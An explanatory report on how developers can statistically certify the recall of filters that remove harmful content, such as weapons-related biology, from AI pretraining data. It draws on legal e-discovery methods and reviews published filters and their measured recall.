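# Certifying the recall of filters that remove harmful content from AI training data

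## What it means to certify a filter's recall

Developers of large language models often filter their training text to remove certain harmful material. A filter's recall is the share of that material that it removes. Certifying recall means using a random sample to show, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that this share is at least some figure, such as 95%. Most of the methods for doing this come from the law, where litigants have argued for over a decade about how to prove that a search found nearly everything it should have.

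### How a filter works and why developers use one

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus, through the model and adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections until it predicts the text well. The model acquires its core knowledge in this stage, which takes the most data and computing power. Much of the corpus usually comes from the web, and no one could read it all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers have found abusive and even illegal content in common pretraining datasets, and it lists filtering with both high precision and high recall among the field's open needs.

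Some of this material is dangerous because of what a model can learn from it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it could help people with only basic technical training build them. A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the knowledge afterwards, but this often leaves some of the knowledge in place or damages other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a few hundred steps of further training are enough to undo the existing safeguards on such models, whereas the paper's filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on text related to biological threats. The filtered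 models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so filtering is one defence among several. Developers also filter for more ordinary reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and sensitive personal data among the material removed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) outlines a simple procedure in which the developer labels the corpus with a classifier, drops the unwanted part and trains on the rest. The classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score each document, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be target material. Target material is anything that meets the developer's written definition of what should be removed. The developer then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. The remaining documents make up what lawyers call the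 null set.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more target documents but also removes more harmless ones, and with them some useful knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology. There is some reason to favour a low threshold. *DETER* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a filtered model quickly gets better at the unwanted subject once even a few target documents get through the filter. The study, which targeted medical text, set its threshold low enough to remove 99% of the medical documents in a test set, although more than half of the documents it removed there were not medical.

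### Four counts and the measures built on them

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are target material, and a filter with a high threshold removes 40 documents. Someone who knew which documents were target material could sort the corpus into four groups.

| | Target material | Not target material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 38 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) | 40 |
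| Filter keeps | 62 (false negatives) | 9,898 (true negatives) | 9,960 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This is a contingency table, also known as a confusion matrix. Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts, the measures are:

- Recall, the share of all target documents that the filter removes: TP / (TP + FN) = 38 / 100 = 38%.
- Precision, the share of removed documents that are target material: TP / (TP + FP) = 38 / 40 = 95%.
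- Prevalence, the share of the whole corpus that is target material (lawyers say "richness"): (TP + FN) / 10,000 = 1%.
- Elusion, the share of the null set that is target material: FN / (FN + TN) = 62 / 9,960 = 0.62%.
- Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter handles correctly: (TP + TN) / 10,000 = 99.36%.

So the developer could truthfully report that the filter classifies 99.4% of documents correctly, that 95% of what it removes is target material, and that only 0.6% of what it leaves behind is target material. But the model would still train on 62 of the 100 target documents.

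Accuracy is misleading here because true negatives dominate the score. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the example of a search that finds nothing. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a reviewer who marks every document irrelevant scores 99% on accuracy and 1% on elusion. Precision doesn't measure what a filter missed, because it depends only on the documents the filter removed, and the misses are among those it kept.

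Elusion at least concerns the misses, which may be why people so often mistake it for the complement of recall. But its denominator is the null set, and the null set is huge. The two measures are linked by

recall = 1 − elusion × (share of the corpus kept) / prevalence

which in the example gives 1 − 0.0062 × 0.996 / 0.01, or 38%. Elusion therefore means little until one sets it beside prevalence. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law-journal article of 2026, work through a case with a million documents, a tenth of them relevant, in which an elusion of 5% goes with a recall of only 55%. Rarer targets make matters worse. If one document in 10,000 is target material, a filter with 95% recall must get elusion down to about one in 200,000.

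When the developer lowers the threshold, the filter removes 250 documents from the same corpus and catches 95 of the 100 targets.

| | No filter | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 0 | 40 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 99.36% | 98.40% |
| Precision | undefined | 95% | 38% |
| Elusion | 1.00% | 0.62% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 0% | 38% | 95% |

The low threshold has the lowest accuracy, worse even than using no filter, but it is the only one of the three options that removes most of the harmful content. A developer who tuned the filter for accuracy or precision would choose a higher threshold.

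People make this mistake in practice. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files of a case about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of the documents they looked at were relevant, and they had no sign that they were missing the other 80%.

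### From a measurement to a certificate

Nobody can fill in the table for a real corpus, because that would require a correct judgement on every document. Instead, a developer can draw documents at random, have competent people judge them, and treat those judgements as the truth. These are called reference labels (lawyers also say "gold standard"). The developer then checks what the filter did with each document that the labellers marked as target material.

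Suppose the sample contains 100 target documents and the filter removed 97 of them. The natural estimate of recall is 97%, but a different random sample might have given 94% or 99%. The developer should allow for this variation by reporting a confidence bound. For 97 out of 100, the standard exact calculation gives a lower bound of 92.4% at the 95% confidence level. If the filter's true recall were below 92.4%, a sample at least this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. The developer may therefore claim a recall of at least 92.4%, but not of at least 95%, even though the estimate is 97%.

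The confidence level describes the method, not the particular result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines it in terms of repeated sampling. If a thousand auditors each drew their own sample from the same corpus and computed a 95% lower bound, on average at least 950 of the bounds would be at or below the true recall. The other auditors would have bounds that were too high because of the samples they happened to draw, and they would have no way of knowing it. Lawyers more often quote a two-sided interval, but for a safety claim the lower limit is the one that matters.

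A recall certificate states such a bound in this form: "with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the documents in corpus C that meet definition D under labelling procedure L were removed". The confidence level describes how often the method errs, while the recall figure describes how much the filter caught. The two need not match, and a developer could instead claim 99% recall with 90% confidence.

The three letters matter as much as the numbers. Without C, a reader cannot tell whether the figure describes the model's training text or a convenient test set with a different mix of documents. The 99% in *DETER*, for instance, was measured on a test set. D matters because a filter's recall depends on how its target is defined. The same filter may catch nearly every laboratory protocol but miss half of the general discussion of the same pathogens.

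L is the easiest to overlook. Competent experts disagree about a surprising number of documents, so recall always depends on who labels them. Grossman and Cormack give a deliberately absurd example in which an exact copy of the reference labels is scored against the originals. The copy achieves 100% recall, but that result doesn't measure quality. A developer who tests a filter against labels supplied by the filter's own classifier comes close to doing this, so the labellers must work independently and without knowing what the filter decided. The confidence level accounts only for random sampling error, which a larger sample reduces. It doesn't account for systematic error in the labels, which remains however large the sample is.

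### The field that has had to prove recall

In a civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. E-discovery is the process of finding and handing over the electronic ones. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a case in which Netflix handed over almost 15 million pages. Reading everything is impractical, so lawyers turned to technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a classifier learns from reviewers' decisions and then chooses or ranks the documents for them to read.

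This field is useful to a developer because its parties have reason to distrust each other. The party that searches has an interest in not finding damaging documents, and its opponent never sees the documents it did not turn over. When the opponent says that the production is incomplete and the searching party replies that its process was sound, a judge has to decide between them. Because of such disputes, a party may now have to prove its recall, which was originally a measure in computer science.

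Lewis and colleagues divide TAR into two kinds of workflow. In a two-phase review, the classifier is trained first and used afterward. Reviewers label a set of documents and the classifier learns from it. In a common version, they also label a separate random set, the control set, which is used only to test the classifier. They repeat the labeling and training until the results are good enough. Then they freeze the classifier, score the whole collection and set a cutoff. Documents that score above the cutoff go forward, and the rest go unread. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) points out that an ordinary keyword search already works this way, with a keyword list instead of a classifier.

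In a one-phase review, training and review are a single loop. Reviewers read the documents that the classifier currently ranks highest, and the classifier learns from their answers and ranks the remaining documents again, until someone stops the review. There is no final classifier or cutoff, so a document counts as found if a reviewer reached it before the review stopped. Recall therefore depends on the stopping point, which makes it harder to certify. In 2021, Lewis and colleagues still attributed the limited use of one-phase review to a lack of valid statistical rules. They also noted that the model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division provided only for two-phase review.

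A pretraining filter resembles a two-phase review. The developer trains the classifier, fixes the threshold and applies both to the whole corpus. Because the filter no longer changes, the developer can then measure its recall on a sample. If the filter works in stages, the sample has to cover all of them. In one version of the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, only documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms go on to the classifier. The list alone cleared 91.58% of their pretraining documents. A target document with fewer than two of the listed terms stays in the corpus however good the classifier is. If the list catches 90% of the targets and the classifier catches 90% of those that reach it, the filter as a whole catches 81%. A certificate has to refer to the recall of the whole filter, so the sample must include documents that the classifier never scored.

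The analogy with the law is imperfect in two respects, the first of which is size. E-discovery collections typically contain hundreds of thousands to a few million documents, while pretraining corpora contain at least hundreds of millions. This difference hardly affects the precision of a random sample, which depends almost entirely on how many documents are sampled. But it does prevent experts from reviewing everything a filter removes. Lawyers usually read the documents their classifier selects before handing them over, and can correct its mistakes as they go. A filter that removes 8% of a corpus of 300 million documents removes 24 million, which is too many for any team of experts to read.

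The other difference is that no opposing party inspects the result. A litigant who exaggerates recall faces an adversary with its own experts and a motive to check the claim. A developer writes the definition, chooses the labellers, draws the sample and announces the figure, and nobody is entitled to object. The certificate therefore has to partly make up for the missing adversary by describing C, D, L and how the sample was drawn in enough detail for an outsider with access to the corpus to repeat the measurement.

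## What developers have measured so far

Researchers and companies have published recall figures for several filters, and some are very high. Nearly all of these figures, including the 99% in *DETER*, are for a test set, a collection of documents assembled and labelled to test the filter. Certification requires the filter's recall on the training corpus. The two agree if the target documents in the test set are like a random sample of those in the corpus. If they are easier to recognise than those in the corpus, the test-set figure is too high, and adding more documents of the same kind doesn't correct it.

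No developer appears to have published a confidence bound on a pretraining filter's recall or the results of labelling a random sample of the filter's null set.

### Test documents that resemble the training documents

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in unusual detail. It targets what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study openly. They took their examples from the papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, an expert-written multiple-choice test of this knowledge. Of these papers, 24,453 cover the target subjects and 66,360 cover general biology.

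The first stage of the filter is a list of keywords. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. These range from the name of a laboratory kit to broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses".

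The simpler version, which the researchers call the strong filter, removes every document that contains at least two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of a pretraining corpus of about 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million. In the two-stage version, these documents go on to the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT, which scores each document in pieces on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter removes a document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a very cautious threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

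O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on two sets of documents. On the first it had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. On the second, which added some web documents to the first, it had a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Target documents in the test | Number | Caught by the keyword list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
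| Papers and rewritten papers (first set) | 9,782 | 9,588 | 98.02% |
| Added web documents | 1,027 | 1,027 | 100% |
| Both together (second set) | 10,809 | 10,615 | 98.21% |

Every target document in the first set is either a paper from the collection that supplied the keywords or a rewrite of one. The researchers held back 2,444 target papers for testing and had a smaller Llama model rewrite each one three times, as lecture transcripts, exams or articles, because the knowledge could appear on the web in forms other than a scientific paper. But a rewrite probably keeps most of the paper's technical vocabulary, which is all that a keyword list is matched against. A forum post that explains a procedure in everyday words might contain none of the 6,178 terms. The 9,782 documents also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they derive from only about a quarter as many papers,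 and a list that misses one version of a paper is more likely to miss the others.

The added documents come from the web, as they should, but the researchers chose them from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, and then had Llama label them. The list therefore catches all 1,027 targets by definition, which alone accounts for the rise in recall. The selection also explains the fall in precision, because all 6,637 harmless web documents in the second set count as false positives. Neither change gives any information about target documents on the web that the list misses. Adding enough documents chosen this way would bring the measured recall arbitrarily close to 100%.

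The web labels do give a rough idea of how much target material the list removed. Llama judged about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged web documents to be target material, or 11%. If those documents were typical, the 34.5 million that the strong filter removed include about 3.9 million targets. The list's recall on the corpus then depends on how many more there are among the 375 million documents it left behind:

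| Elusion | Target documents missed | Recall on the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 5,200 | 72,000 | 98.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 99% |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the list probably removes the vast majority of target documents. They may well be right, because people who write about virology tend to use its terms. But the researchers do not report labelling a random sample of the documents left behind, so there is no way to tell which row of the table applies. A labelled sample of those documents would show this, but it would have to be large to detect rates this low.

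The developers do not report ModernBERT's recall, so the recall of the two-stage filter is unknown even on the test sets, though it cannot exceed the keyword list's.

### Synthetic documents and machine labels

When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built their filter for weapons-related text, they had no labelled documents to test it on, so they generated some. The harmful documents were answers to questions from the WMDP test, written by a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that does not refuse requests. The harmless ones were the ordinary model's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

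They tried six methods of classification, ranging from a list of hazardous names to a large language model with written instructions, and scored all but the list of names on these documents. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the harmful content, did best with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Recall can't be calculated from either score alone, because an F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92% to 100%, depending on the precision, and an F1 of 0.94 with any recall from 89% to 100%. Precision in turn depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless documents in the test set, which is unrelated to the ratio in a real corpus.

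The choice of test documents is a bigger problem than the choice of measure. Every document was a language model's answer to an exam question, and a classifier could do well just by identifying which of the two exams an answer came from. Web pages and scientific papers look quite different from these answers. The top-scoring classifier also used a model from the same family that wrote the documents, which may have made its task easier.

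Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used real web pages but had a language model label them. Their Microsoft classifier, HarmFormer, covers five kinds of harm, including hate and violence, sexual content and self-harm. It is meant to separate "toxic" pages, which promote the harm, from pages that only discuss it. On a test set of about 14,000 pages, labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o using a detailed prompt, HarmFormer had a recall of 81% for toxic pages and a precision of 88%. The recall figure means that HarmFormer classified as toxic 81% of the pages GPT-4o had labelled toxic.

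GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Mendu and colleagues compared its answers with those of human experts on 491 pages, and it had found 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic. If HarmFormer catches 81% of those, it catches about 64% of the pages that experts would call toxic, plus any that GPT-4o missed but HarmFormer catches. There may be few of these, because HarmFormer was trained on GPT-4o's answers and so probably misses some of the same kinds of pages.

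Even the expert labels don't measure recall across the whole web. To find candidates for the 491 pages, Mendu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a million random web pages and a deliberately broad prompt to pick out anything remotely connected with the five harms. It picked about 50,000. The researchers took most of the 491 pages from these and added some unrelated pages for variety, so a toxic page among the other 950,000 had little chance of entering the test. They had earlier tested the broad prompt on about 200 pages found by searching the web for each topic, and it caught everything it should have. A perfect score on 200 toxic pages drawn at random would support a lower bound of 98.5% on the prompt's recall at the 95% confidence level, but pages that a search engine returns for a query about a harmful topic are probably among the easiest to recognise.

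HarmFormer's results also show how much overall recall can depend on the mix of documents. Its recall was 88% for sexual content but only 44% for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues selected their test pages by source, harm and topic, so the mix was partly their choice. If most of the toxic pages in a corpus were hate speech, the classifier's overall recall would be much lower than 81%.

### Inspecting what the filter removed

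Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents that their classifier had flagged, and found that these were the kind of material they wanted to remove. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few random documents that their two-stage filter had removed, and found that many were harmless, including an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a discussion of how to protect software from reverse engineering. Both are checks on precision. They can help a developer keep more harmless data, but they cannot find harmful documents that the filter missed.

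*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a harm classifier, but the audit covered only documents that the classifier had scored 3 or higher, about a tenth of the corpus. The researchers kept these documents and attached a written reflection to each for the model to learn from. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Of 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4, it raised only three to severe. As the paper notes, the audit doesn't measure false negatives below the threshold, so these results don't show how often the classifier missed harmful documents in the other nine-tenths of the corpus.

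OpenAI looked for misses in 2022, when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to misjudge. It then searched the unlabelled images for close neighbours of these and had people label what it found.

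This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but it doesn't yield an estimate of recall, because the search finds misses that resemble known ones and doesn't show how many others remain. OpenAI set the final threshold to favour recall over precision because it can always teach a model more later, but making a model forget is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless. This shows how much data OpenAI was willing to lose for the sake of recall, but it doesn't measure recall, since a filter can remove many harmless images and still miss harmful ones of a kind that its makers never thought to label.

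### Judging a filter by the model trained on the filtered data

To verify that its filters worked, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered ones. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or violent material on request. Researchers who filter text run similar comparisons using written tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, for example, compares models on multiple-choice and free-response questions and on how well they predict text. These tests measure what the model can do, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. They can show that a filter had an effect, but developers cannot calculate the filter's recall from the size of that effect.

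The results of O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of their data and gave them two tests based on WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice test includes all four options in the prompt. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, the options never appear together, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. Chance is 25% on both tests, and a lower score indicates less knowledge of the target material.

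The strong filter used only the keyword list throughout training. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but used both stages for the final part, called annealing. In annealing, the model trains on a smaller set with more high-quality and specialised text.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
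| Target knowledge, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Target knowledge, completion | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Both filters worked to some extent. They brought the model down to about chance on the completion test, but the filtered models stayed well above chance on multiple choice. Those models may have learned from target documents that the filters missed, reasoned from ordinary biology, or exploited clues in the remaining questions. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

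The tests also do not reliably rank the filters by recall. The strong filter removed everything that the weak filter removed and more, so its recall cannot be lower. It did slightly better on the completion test, as expected, but the model trained with the weak filter showed slightly less knowledge on the multiple-choice test. This may be partly because the researchers replaced the documents that the weak filter removed with others that ModernBERT had cleared, so the two models' training data differed in what was added as well as what was removed. Some of the difference may also be noise.

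Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their chosen filter, the fine-tuned small model, lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance was again 25%, the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they report as a reduction of 33%. This figure doesn't measure the filter's recall, because a fact may appear in many documents, and a filter could remove most of them without changing the model's answer. Some questions may also be answerable from the ordinary chemistry and biology that Chen and colleagues wanted to keep. They don't report what share of the corpus the filter removed, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

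In one of their training runs, however, high classifier scores did not produce an effective filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small model. The two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96, but the benefit of the first step was lost, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

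Chen and colleagues suggest that distribution shift caused this, meaning that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers. They add that harm may be too subtle to define in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn from examples. If the second classifier only re-examined documents that the first had flagged, it may have put back many that mattered. A labelled sample of what the combined filter left in the corpus could have tested that explanation directly, without training a model.

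Researchers can study how a filter's recall affects what a model learns by setting the miss rate themselves, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does with simulated classifiers. But a developer filtering a real corpus doesn't know the miss rate.

### What developers disclose about current models

Filtering is now an established safeguard. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, lists it among the common ways of limiting what a model can do, with a caveat about their effectiveness. In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* counted it among five current practices, along with post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

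Developers publish little about how well their own filters work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Company documents from 2026 are hardly more specific. The filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the kinds of content removed but gives no error rates, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

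System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, tend to cover data filtering in a sentence or two. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it used its moderation service and safety classifiers "to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed this to "help prevent or reduce". The newer wording better describes a filter that misses some harmful content, but readers still can't tell whether it misses 1% of that content or half.

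Developers also publish summaries of their training data for the European Union on a standard form, which includes a field for the removal of illegal content. In that field, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists measures that the company may use: keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, fills the field with a single sentence that mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither company gives the amount removed or an estimate of recall, and the form requires only a "general description of measures taken". The field is also limited to illegal content, but much of the text that could help someone build a weapon, such as a published virology paper, is legal.

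## Deciding what to count and how high recall must be

Before a developer can measure recall on a training corpus, someone has to decide which documents belong to the target, whether to count whole documents or parts of them, and how to treat copies. These decisions can change the result more than sampling error does, so they should come before sampling. Suppose a filter removed 95 of the 100 target documents in a sample. If the developer rereads the five misses and decides that three of them were not target material, recall rises from 95% to 97.9% (95 out of 97), although the filter has not changed. Some of the 95 may be just as doubtful, but the developer has no reason to reread them.

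### Defining the target

Short descriptions of a target leave it unclear whether many documents count. Chen and colleagues targeted harmful information about weapons, while O'Brien and colleagues targeted text on "dual-use" biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. An ordinary virology paper could easily fit the second description but not the first.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives a more detailed definition. In it, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They count symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and so on as medical, and exclude public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy, among other things. They based this division mostly on the subjects in the medical tests they later gave their models. This suits their experiment, but a filter with perfect recall by this definition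 would leave in a lot of text that most people would call medical.

Even a list like this doesn't settle every case. An article about the spread of measles through a city is epidemiology, but it probably describes the symptoms too. A definition therefore needs borderline examples with a decision on each. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, they might include these:

| Borderline document | What the definition has to settle |
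|---|---|
| A news report that names a pathogen but describes no methods | Whether the subject alone is enough |
| A published paper with a legitimate medical purpose | Whether the author's intention matters, or only what a reader could learn |
| A thriller in which a character makes a poison | Whether fiction counts, and whether the details have to be accurate |
| A badly scanned protocol in Portuguese | Whether the definition covers all languages and damaged text |
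| A harmless web page with one dangerous comment | How much target material a document must contain |

Competent labellers will still disagree about some documents, but at least they will be answering the same question.

A broad definition catches more of the knowledge that worries the developer, but it also removes more of other material, and how much is lost depends on the subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to keep it from learning biology. They assigned each article only the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Their narrow filter removed the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, and their broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

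Under the narrow definition, the narrow filter had perfect recall, because the target was whatever carried the biology label. But articles on neighbouring subjects also contain some biology. The researchers measured how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict biology articles as well as each filtered model did. It would need about 5% of the full training compute to match the narrow filter's model and 4% to match the broad filter's, so the broader definition added little. On the neighbouring subjects, the narrow filter set the model back by the equivalent of 7% of its training compute and the broad filter by 67%.

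Filtering broadly sacrificed much less performance on other material in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which studied models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of on text. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, compared nested definitions ranging from the proteins of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives. For a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest definition removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and had about 1.6 times the effect on how well the model predicted viral proteins. The model's performance on other proteins barely changed. The narrower filters mostly affected the viral families they removed, which suggests that a model may stay proficient in whatever a definition leaves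 out.

### Documents, passages or tokens

Most filters keep or remove whole documents, so the document is the natural unit for a certificate, but a document can mix target material with other text. Rathi and Radford also built a classifier for tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a model reads text, and used it to see how medical content was distributed over their corpus of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and 37% were more than a tenth medical, but their document classifier labelled just 18% as medical. At least 59% of all documents therefore contained some medical text and would have passed the document filter, and at least 19% of all documents were more than a tenth medical and would have passed it too.

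None of these is necessarily an error. The document labels came from a prompt about whether a document was explicitly focused on medical science or research, and a page that mentions a treatment in passing is not. So a filter could have perfect recall by document and still leave a large amount of medical text in the corpus. Removing whole documents also removes harmless text, since only half of the tokens in the documents classified as medical were medical.

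For the same reason, scores for different units can't be compared. On test sets drawn from the educational web pages, the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894, yet the token classifier was by far the better filter. At the largest size Rathi and Radford trained, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about a 7,000th of the computing power, and the document-filtered model with about a 30th. The two F1 scores are for different tasks with different reference labels, and the document score doesn't count medical passages in documents that are mainly about something else.

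Tokens are a poor unit for human labellers, who can't tell from the word "virus" alone whether a text is about disease or computers. A passage of a few paragraphs gives them enough context. One workable compromise is to sample documents, have labellers mark the target passages in each, and count any document with at least one such passage as target material. The developer can report recall both by document and by amount of target text. The second figure shows whether the filter tends to miss long documents, such as a textbook in which only one chapter is dangerous.

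### Counting copies

Web corpora contain many copies of the same text, and these copies affect what a model learns. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models reproduce duplicated sequences much more often than unique ones. In an early experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 reproduced every web address in the test that had occurred at least 33 times in its training data, while the smallest version reproduced none. The repetitions had an effect even when they were all in a single document.

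Recall can be much higher or lower if a developer counts every copy of a text instead of counting each distinct text once. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 distinct target texts and the filter misses ten of them, for a recall of 99%. If one of the ten appears 200 times and every other text appears once, the filter has removed only 990 of 1,199 copies, or 83%. Now suppose the filter misses 100 of the 1,000 texts, but one of the texts it catches appears 9,000 times and every other text appears once. Recall is 90% by distinct text and 99% by copy.

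Because the model trains on every copy, recall by copy better describes what it was exposed to. This figure should cover the training corpus after the developer has removed duplicates, and count a text twice if the model trains on it twice. Recall by distinct text is a useful second figure because it shows whether a few widely copied documents account for most of the filter's success.

### Weighting misses by harm

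Ordinary recall treats a passing description of a pathogen and a set of working instructions as equally important. A developer who thinks otherwise can give each target document a weight and calculate

harm-weighted recall = total weight of removed target documents / total weight of all target documents

In this invented example, the filter misses ten of 1,000 target documents, but six of the ten are of the most dangerous kind.

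| Kind of document | Number | Missed | Recall | Weight of each | Total weight | Weight missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General discussion | 900 | 2 | 99.8% | 1 | 900 | 2 |
| Detailed research | 90 | 2 | 97.8% | 10 | 900 | 20 |
| Working instructions | 10 | 6 | 40% | 100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 99% | | 2,800 | 622 |

Recall is 99% by document and 78% by harm. With the same weights and any ten misses, harm-weighted recall could range from 64%, if the filter missed all the instructions, to 99.6%, if it missed only general discussion. Real filters might do better or worse on the dangerous documents than on the rest. Instructions may contain many technical terms that are easy to detect, but they are rare, so a classifier has few examples to learn from.

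Nobody knows the right weights. If the weights in the example were 1, 3 and 10, harm-weighted recall would be 95%. Adding up the harm of individual documents may also be wrong, because a second set of instructions adds little harm if an equivalent one has already passed the filter. It seems better to define the kinds of document in advance and report recall for each. This needs no weights, and readers would see the 40% in the table immediately. However, it requires more labelling, because each kind needs enough examples for a useful confidence bound.

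### What a model learns from the misses

How high recall must be depends on how much a model learns from the documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories, using Spanish as the content to be filtered out. They had a language model translate 466 million tokens of English stories into Spanish, which produced another 718 million tokens, and trained 64-million-parameter models on the mixture. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set exactly what share of the Spanish a simulated filter would miss.

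They measured how well each model predicted Spanish text. With plain filtering, the protection fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories stayed in the data, and a filter with 99% recall was clearly worse than a perfect one. But the missed 1% of the Spanish was about 7 million tokens, or 1.5% of everything the model then trained on, and simple stories with a small vocabulary may be an efficient way to learn a language. The researchers describe their small models as a proof of concept, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real corpus.

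The same experiment suggests that the recall a developer needs depends on what else the developer does. Shilov and colleagues also tried a method that steers what the model learns from known target text into a small set of its parameters, which they delete after training. Much of what the model learned from unrecognised Spanish ended up in those parameters too. When the simulated classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. The method also made the model's English slightly worse. In their simulations, filtering alone matched this method at keeping Spanish out only when the filter had perfect recall.

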